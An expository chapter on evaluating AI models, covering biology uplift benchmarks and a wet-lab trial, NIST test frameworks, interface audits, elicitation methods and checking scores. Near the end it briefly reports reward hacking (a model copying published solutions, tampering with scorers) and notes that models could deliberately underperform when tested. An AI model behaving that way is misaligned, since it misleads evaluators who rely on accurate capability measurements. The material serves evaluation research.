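The benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a language model called Beam, VCT tests laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Random guessing on a question with ten statements would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

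Experts who could use any resource except language models and colleagues averaged 22.2%. OpenAI's o3, the leading reasoning model of early 2025, outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. In a bottleneck assessment that measures models against experts, this result is worrying.

VCT scores are not always comparable, because evaluators may use different parts of the test. According to the Beam report, the full benchmark has 279 questions, but 172 need images, so Beam answered only the other 107. With 107 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of more than nine percentage points either way. The report warns against reading the result as a score on the whole benchmark.

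A model that answers questions well may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave VCT and seven other biology tests to novices, with and without several language models. On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% with only the internet, so the assisted novices beat the experts' average. The researchers describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tests, but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The VCT result comes from only ten people, though each answered many questions.

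The assisted novices often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test they scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2%. The novices evidently missed some of the information the models could have given them, even when the task was only to choose between written statements.

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site studied the question in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The team chose the models partly for their scores on VCT, so the trial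 came close to directly testing what those scores mean.

Over eight weeks, the volunteers attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks, from using a pipette to producing a virus that stood in for a dangerous one. The organisers gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. Couriers who took no part in the assessment collected and shuffled the two groups' samples so the assessors did not know whose work they were judging.

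The main measure was whether a volunteer finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

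The models may still have helped. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most plausibly gave a modest benefit. The pooled estimate makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for people like these volunteers.

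Hong and colleagues point first to the virology questions to explain why models that beat the experts at them helped so little. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know which question to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The volunteers may also have used the models badly. For instance, 40% of those who had models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But heavier users were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

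Another explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which people learn by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which fits this idea. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that bad advice from the models was also to blame. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND studied the volunteers' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on how the volunteers chose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a step that involves no manual work.

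In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded at the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied. That rate is probably optimistic for novices in general, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, it suggests that the models were responsible for some of the failures that had been attributed to the volunteers' manual skill.

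The same researchers report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. The models still have trouble with complete plans. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for designing laboratory procedures of this kind, the strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27.0% of the tasks that required a full protocol. The models could handle many of the individual operations but did not reliably put them together, and their failures rarely came from missing knowledge. With ten attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of 50 tasks at least once, which would help an expert who can recognise the good attempt more than a novice who can't.

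Neither VCT nor the trial settles how dangerous the models are. VCT involves no laboratory work. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the volunteers did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Neither measured how much a model helps a trained biologist, who can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They based this on examples of models' guidance, and the trial shows how far good guidance can be from a finished result. But its volunteers were mostly students paid by the hour, and a determined attacker might persist where they gave up. Brent and McKelvey also want benchmarks that follow the structure of the whole task, which would bring benchmark design closer to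 the threat-first approach.

Another question is what a given amount of uplift would mean for the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These estimates are informed opinions that no trial can check directly.

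### What a trial costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the people who ran it, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. So a trial doesn't always cost more than a benchmark. A benchmark can be rerun on each new model, but most biology benchmarks lose much of their value within months, once models beat the experts, so the yearly costs of trials and benchmarks are closer than this reuse suggests. Skilled staff were harder to find than money for the trial, which took four people more than a year.

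Time is the more serious problem. According to METR, developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. Four leading models came out during the trial, and the organisers gave volunteers new models from the three companies as they appeared. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of the 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, when hardly anyone had time to benefit. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and by then they described an earlier generation of models.

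Changing the models during a trial also makes it harder to attribute the result to any one of them, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version. However, a fixed version is less realistic than an updated one, and people may soon stop using it. The guidelines also warn about people in the comparison group who use AI anyway. At Active Site, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally for study help, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

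Sample size is another limitation. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies of this type had ten people or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of them, a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. The Active Site trial, with 153 volunteers, was the largest so far, but it was still too small to support firm conclusions from its results.

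The number needed depends on how often people succeed. If $p_1$ is the success rate without the model and $p_2$ the rate with it, the usual approximation for the size of each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ reflect how much risk of a false alarm and of a missed effect the researchers accept. The Active Site team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. For a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the formula gives a little over 70 people per group, close to the 75 the team planned for.

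The tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group finished. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By the formula, a 90% chance would require roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as the trial had. Low success rates are hard to avoid in a realistic simulation of something difficult, so the researchers also tracked the smaller steps toward finishing.

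METR's post proposes a compromise in which developers keep testing each model with benchmarks, while independent teams run large trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. This would suit models that a company hosts itself, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, but not models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them.

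### Testing ordinary applications with people

Most organisations that use AI have more ordinary failures to worry about, such as a travel assistant that invents a bus route. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for designing assessments of any AI system. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST announced the draft on August 7, 2026, and took comments until October 6.

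The method has four stages, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication. An organisation first sets out its objectives and organises the evaluation around them, then defines what to measure and builds the assessment. In the later stages, it takes the measurements and interprets the evidence. The publication's commentator thinks this order guards against a familiar failing, in which an organisation gets very good at proving that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

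NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon because, like a decathlon, it consists of several events. *Events* and *tools* produce data on *blocks*, which relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. For example, a company with a travel assistant might collect data on a block about factual accuracy from two events, one with scripted questions and one with real travellers. A TEVV-Athlon starts from whatever the organisation wants the system to achieve or avoid, whereas the Forum's assessments start from a catastrophe. The value of a TEVV-Athlon therefore depends heavily on how well the organisation states its goals.

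NIST had already tried a mixture of tests in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which used three harmless scenarios in place of real risks (NIST, 2025). A television assistant had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, and a travel planner had to avoid confident falsehoods. Each application had rules about what it must withhold and what it must provide, so refusing to say anything would also have broken them.

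The applications went through three kinds of testing. *Model testing* used a fixed list of prompts, as a benchmark does. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people used it as they might in everyday life, such as to plan their own trip. Seven annotators then judged a total of 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires about their experience. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

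| Test | Travel planner (application A) | Television assistant (application B) | Meal planner (application C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each is a different application with a different task, but the differences within a column are informative. The fixed prompts alone would have made the travel planner look almost free of risk, but its risk score was three to four times as high when people attacked it or simply used it. The meal planner did far worse on the fixed prompts than with human testers.

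In all three columns, the overall score equals the highest of the three scores above it. This rule is cautious, but it means one weak test can determine the overall score. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from just eight fixed prompts, including one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The television assistant had three prompts and the travel planner had five.

People's judgements were also sometimes uncertain or inconsistent. When the annotators first considered whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases. In field testing, users of the travel and meal planners reported less risk than the annotators did, while users of the television assistant reported more. This may be because users notice a spoiled plot more easily than a false claim about a bus route. If so, questionnaires will miss the errors that mislead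 people most.

### The interface and the product

Benchmark designers usually send prompts through a programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. Most people use a chat page, where the developer may add its own instructions, filters and web search. For a threat model that involves ordinary users, a test through the API is therefore useful only if the chat page behaves similarly.

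In an August 2026 audit, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues checked this for ChatGPT. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. They put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the chat page, with web search on and off, and repeated everything three times, which gave them 4,812 answers.

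Without web search, the chat page was slightly less accurate than the API on both benchmarks, scoring 85.9% against 88.5% on SafetyBench. Web search lowered accuracy in every case, but it lowered the API's more. With search turned on, the chat page scored higher on SafetyBench, at 84.4% against the API's 80.6%. On BBQ, the API was more accurate with and without search, though the gap could be due to chance.

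Answers also varied in ways the averages did not show. In the worst case, on the chat page with search, three attempts at the same BBQ question did not all give the same answer for 21% of the questions. Some of this variation is the ordinary randomness of language models, so Encarnación and colleagues compared disagreement within each interface with disagreement between the two. In every condition, answers from different interfaces disagreed 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as answers within the less consistent interface. The interface therefore had its own effect, though a smaller one than the randomness.

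The sources differed far more than the answers did. With search on, the API and the chat page often chose the same answer but had only about 4% of their cited web pages in common. A multiple-choice benchmark gives both full marks if that answer is correct, but the two products are quite different for someone who relies on the explanation or follows the links.

The audit provides less evidence about whether safeguards hold. Encarnación and colleagues found that the model sometimes declined a question on one attempt and answered it on the next, and they argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. But they saw only six refusals, on four questions. The questions were multiple-choice items about bias and safety, and there was little reason to refuse them. An audit of dangerous requests would test the argument better.

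The audit also covers only one company's product over one week, with no user logged in, but it still gives evaluators a reason to test the product itself when their threat model involves its users. They could not correct an API score by a fixed amount, because on SafetyBench the API scored 2.6 points higher than the chat page without web search and 3.8 points lower than the chat page with it.

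## How elicitation changes what a test measures

In the ChatGPT audit, the questions stayed the same, but the scores changed because the product around the model changed. Evaluators also change a model's working conditions on purpose. Sometimes they use standard conditions, giving it the same prompt, tools and number of tries as other models so that they can compare scores. They may also look for the conditions that suit the model best, to find out what it can do with help. A model might solve 40% of a set of hacking puzzles under standard conditions and 60% with help, and both figures would be correct. For most threat models, the score with help matters more because an attacker will use whatever works.

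The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has a checklist for this work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

### What evaluators can change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. An evaluator might clarify an ambiguous instruction, use a format the model handles well, or tell the model to split the task into parts. People can write these variants by hand or have another language model generate and test them.

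Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers offer a setting that controls how much. Higher reasoning effort generally improves results and costs more, according to *Best Practice*, guidance issued in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The benefit varies by subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics.

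Evaluators have to decide when to stop a run. They can cap the number of *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, much as an exam has a time limit. They can also let the model submit another answer in the same run, or give it several fresh runs.

An agent's results also depend on the software around the model, called a *scaffold* or *harness*. It assembles each prompt, passes the model's commands to tools, handles errors, shortens the history when it gets too long and determines when the run ends. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a published score reflects how the harness does all of this, although the score is usually listed under the model's name alone.

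*Fine-tuning* changes the model by training it on further examples. It can bring out an ability that prompting misses, but it can also add a new one, so evaluators have to consider whether an attacker would have the data and access to do the same. Anyone can fine-tune a model they can download. Users of a hosted model can fine-tune it only if the company offers that option, and in 2024 AISI listed opening a fine-tuning service as one of the changes that might call for new tests after release.

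Safeguards also affect what a test measures. When they are on, the test measures what people can get out of the product. The Active Site trial was run with them off, so it measured what the model could contribute if somebody got past them. The Network asks evaluators to record which version they tested and why, along with any jailbreaks they tried and their effects.

How far to push each of these depends on the attacker in the threat model. AISI's checklist notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can pay for. A lone amateur might write a good prompt and spend a few dollars on tokens, while a well-funded group could write its own scaffold and fine-tune a model for it.

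### Keeping tuning separate from the final score

Finding a good set-up takes trial and error, and the trials need test items. The Network recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets with no items in common:

- An *exploratory set* of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does. Evaluators can also use it to check that results roughly match published ones, since a faulty installation can weaken a model without anyone noticing.
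- A *tuning set*, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts, settings and other choices.
- An *evaluation set*, typically the remaining 20–30%, which evaluators leave alone until they have finished tuning and then use for the score they report.

Evaluators should also record every change they make, including the settings they discard, with the reason for each change and its effect on the results. The Network wrote this guidance for automatically scored tests of models and left the problems specific to agents to other documents, but it expects many of the same practices to apply to agents.

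The Network calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 100 items and reports the best result. Suppose also that the prompts are equally good, so that with any of them the model would average 50% on a very large set of similar items. On just 100 items the ten scores will differ by luck, and the evaluator will pick a lucky one. The expected score of the winner is roughly

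$$p + c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-r)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy, $n$ the number of items and $r$ the correlation between the marks that two prompts earn on the same items. The factor $c_m$ is the average size of the largest of $m$ random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. With $r = 0.5$, the best of ten useless variations would score about 55%, and the best of a hundred about 59%. On fresh items, the winning prompt would fall back to 50%. Automated prompt writing makes this worse because it makes a hundred variants as easy to try as ten.

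Apart from luck, a score can rise because an evaluator who has read the failed attempts adds advice to the prompt that helps only with those items. METR (2024) accounted for this in a protocol for testing agents by developing fixes on one set of tasks and checking whether they also worked on another.

Splitting a benchmark makes the final score less precise. If evaluators divide 200 items into sets of 4, 146 and 50 and use the last set for the final score, a score of 70% has a margin of about 13 points either way, compared with 6 for the whole benchmark. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. Evaluators with thousands of items can keep most of them for the final score, but a dozen difficult tasks are too few to provide for exploration and tuning as well as a final score.

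### Counting the best of several attempts

A model that fails once may succeed if it tries again. If its chance of success on a task is $p$, its chance of failing is $1-p$, and its chance of failing $k$ independent attempts in a row is $(1-p)^k$. So

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a task on 5% of single attempts has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. Researchers call the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts *pass@k*.

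The formula applies to one task at a time, so using a benchmark's average score as $p$ can give a very wrong result. Suppose a model averages 5% on 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task, it will solve about 64 of them given twenty attempts at each. If it always solves the same five tasks and never the others, it will still solve only five. Attempts may also not be independent, for instance if the model misreads an instruction the same way every time.

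Counting the best attempt makes sense when an attacker can make many attempts, loses little by failing and can recognise a success. Someone looking for a security hole in a copy of a program on their own computer meets all these conditions, because they can attack the copy repeatedly and see whether each attack works. But a failed attempt to break into a closely watched network may alert the defenders, and a novice with twenty laboratory plans may be unable to tell which one is sound. For the last two threat models, evaluators need the success rate of a single attempt, or of the attempt that a person with the attacker's knowledge would choose.

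The same arithmetic applies when a model causes harm without an attacker. If an agent takes a destructive action in one run out of a thousand, the chance of at least one such action in a thousand independent runs is about 63%. The worst run matters here, but an average over runs would make the agent look almost perfectly safe.

### Larger budgets in cyber tasks

AISI and the security firm Irregular tested how much of a model's ability goes unmeasured when a test caps computation. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, describes how each organisation ran part of its private task collection on leading models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the history of a run as it went along so that the model had room to keep track of its work.

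Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 to 50 million is a fivefold increase, so if the pattern continued, another gain of that size would take 250 million. An average run at AISI's limit still cost only around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60, which even an amateur could afford. Evaluators spend much more because they run many tasks several times each.

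Irregular proposes choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first, because very short runs rarely succeed, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A thrifty attacker would sensibly stop at the lowest point, but that point is a poor guide to what a wealthy attacker could achieve, because someone who needs only one success may be willing to pay more for it.

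The experiment had too few runs to estimate any success rate precisely, and AISI could not determine exactly how much the scaffold and the model each contributed. AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a change in the 80% *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, where the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper.

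*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds outside cybersecurity by running six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other benchmarks. The items and the scaffold stayed the same. Each model ran every task ten times and could submit many answers within a run. In five of the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how good it was). In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

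The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from each of three changes. The first column of figures compares the top of the usual range of token budgets with the study's much higher cap. The second compares a run's first submission with its best. The third compares one long run with ten shorter ones that share the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

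| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions | Ten shorter runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 (on its own scale) | +14.2 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |

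None of these methods works equally well on every benchmark. On HealthBench, longer runs hardly helped, but fresh starts helped more than on any other benchmark. FrontierMath showed roughly the opposite pattern, although that result is based on only twelve tasks. Newer models generally gained less from fresh starts, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

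Some of these gains also depend on someone picking out the best answer. When McFadyen and colleagues graded only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another language model could do much of the picking on some benchmarks.

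The small gains on the programming benchmarks also need careful reading, because a claim about how much elicitation adds means little without the starting point. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of around one point or less, but they started from the top of the usual budget range, which was already about 7 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's summary reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

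### Better agent software

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tested how much the choice of scaffold matters, using a corrected version of the benchmark in the table above with 642 programming tasks. Three downloadable models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, attempted every task once with each of three scaffolds, under the same time limit. The plainest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

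The gap in success rate between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Extra tools did not always help, as Inkling solved 89.9% of the tasks with the plain scaffold and 84.1% with Pi. Overall, scaffold choice accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in success, while differences between tasks accounted for 32%. Scaffold choice had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and twice as many with mini-swe-agent.

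The two stronger models solved at least 96% of these tasks with nearly every scaffold, so they had little room to improve. The differences between scaffolds were larger on the 51 hardest tasks. Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, while Kimi K3 solved 41 with Pi and 45 with OpenCode. The 0.3% figure therefore probably understates how much scaffolds matter on difficult tasks.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests improved software more directly. METR usually runs agents with its own general-purpose scaffolds, and critics suspected that the companies' commercial coding tools would do much better. METR therefore ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex on its usual tasks. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%. METR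 thinks the commercial tools may have done no better partly because people normally supervise them as they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to respond.

METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. This contrasts with AISI's cyber results, and AISI cites METR's work as a sign that its own findings may not extend to all software tasks.

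Scaffolds made a larger difference for some other models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a coding benchmark that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For the later Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%. Perhaps stronger models need less help from scaffolds, although the later figures cover fewer scaffolds and mix two models. Scaffolds still affect the scores of newer models, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

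Small experiments can exaggerate such differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on the same 15 customer-service tasks with four scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 27 points, or four tasks. But when the researchers reran one combination of model and scaffold with nothing changed, its score went from 73% to 87%, or two tasks, so half of the largest effect could have come from chance alone.

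### Comparable scores and best efforts

The Network recommends always marking answers in the same way. It says that how strictly to standardise the prompts and settings that produce those answers depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model could do.

Adapting the test conditions to each model can also be unfair, since one model may get a week of careful tuning and another only an afternoon, and companies know their own models best. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, the scores companies report using their own scaffolds are 2–4% higher than the best results with open-source scaffolds, because of choices about prompts, answer selection and computation. A buyer who compares two such scores is therefore partly comparing the companies' engineering work.

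Fixed conditions don't solve this completely, because the common scaffold may itself favour one model. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this matters for published leaderboards. Their reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{lasting differences}}{\text{lasting differences} + \text{noise}}$$

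On nine agent benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold. On the same data, it was between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models alone. A model that happens to work well with one scaffold has a real advantage as part of that system, but that advantage is noise for anyone who wants to rank the models.

Adding test items hardly makes the ranking of models more reliable. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the ranking's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing the models with more scaffolds would raise it more. The estimates for single benchmarks are rough because each had only two or three scaffolds, but the gap in reliability between ranking systems and ranking models appears on all nine benchmarks.

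Evaluators can sometimes report both kinds of result. McFadyen and colleagues recommend running all models under the same protocol across a wide range of token budgets and publishing the whole curve. Readers can then compare models at any budget and see whether a model was still improving when the test stopped. This controls for differences in computation, but not for differences in the effort people spend on prompts and scaffolds.

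### Too much help, and never enough

Elicitation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is when evaluators give it help that no realistic attacker would have. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, compared with 9.3 when it didn't. A programmer can get such feedback by running the code, but someone with an open question about laboratory technique usually cannot. McFadyen and colleagues consider this feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists.

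Tools can inflate a score too. While repairing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them, so about a third of these successes on a test meant to measure programming came from looking up the answer. Real attackers can also use the internet, but it won't have the answer to a new problem.

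It is harder to show that a model can't do a task than to show that it can. One success proves that the model can do the task with the help it had, but a failure doesn't prove that it would fail again or with better help. Even a model that succeeds 45% of the time would fail five attempts in a row about one time in twenty, because $(1-0.45)^5 \approx 0.05$. Evaluators would need 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and even a 5% rate matters if an attacker can try twenty times.

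Even 59 failures would set a limit only for one combination of prompt, scaffold and budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. A curve that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that the score might rise again with a different scaffold or way of using the tokens. Models could also deliberately underperform if they recognise that they are being tested. New methods may appear after the evaluation, and AISI has listed new agent frameworks and new ways around safeguards among the reasons to test a model again.

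Evaluators therefore need a rule for when to stop. METR's 2024 protocol requires evaluators to summarize why each failed run failed. They may then count a failure against the model if, for instance, they tried and failed to fix its cause on the development tasks, or if it remained after they had dealt with the five biggest sources of failure there. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether a larger token budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. This check can show when more tokens are unlikely to help, but it can't rule out that a better scaffold would.

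## From test results to a safety judgement

At the end of a test, evaluators have a score and a *transcript* of every run, which records what the model wrote, the commands it gave and what the computer returned. They still have to decide whether the runs were scored correctly, what the results imply for the threat model and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Checking the marks

A scorer may wrongly pass a run because the model looked up the answer or tampered with the scoring program, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It may also wrongly fail a run, for instance because the instructions left out something the scorer checks. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is and broken tasks make it look less capable, so evaluators who look for only one will bias the result.

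Sometimes the scorer works as designed but checks too little. METR encountered this problem in 2025, when two of its results seemed to conflict. Its benchmark suggested that a leading model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. But according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), experienced programmers in a controlled trial took 19% longer to complete tasks on their own open-source projects with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

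METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an attempt to reconcile the two. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. Human programmers had already done the same tasks, in 1.3 hours on average, and had written automatic tests for the finished code. The model could not see these tests, and its code passed all of them in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read the code from 15 runs and judged that the projects could not accept any of it without meaningful extra work.

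Only four of those 15 runs had passed the automatic tests, so the comparison rests on very few cases. In all four, the model had written too few tests of its own. Three had inadequate documentation and three had formatting problems. One did not implement the core function correctly, although it had passed every test. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The runs that passed the tests had therefore saved a programmer part of the job, but all of them still needed work.

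Both projects have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic agent with little tuning. Four runs are also too few to show that acceptable code is rare. If half of all passing code were acceptable, four rejections in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short article about METR's research, later reported that human maintainers rejected half of the submissions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the projects' conventions.

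How much this gap matters depends on the threat model. A company that wants AI to replace its programmers needs code that others can maintain. A criminal who wants to break into a computer once doesn't need documentation, so the automatic test may be the better measure for that purpose.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5 and its successor

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025 and concluded that modest further development of such models was unlikely to create two particular dangers. In November 2025, METR applied much the same method to a successor and explained its reasoning in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*. The two assessments show how much work is needed to get from a benchmark score to a conclusion about safety.

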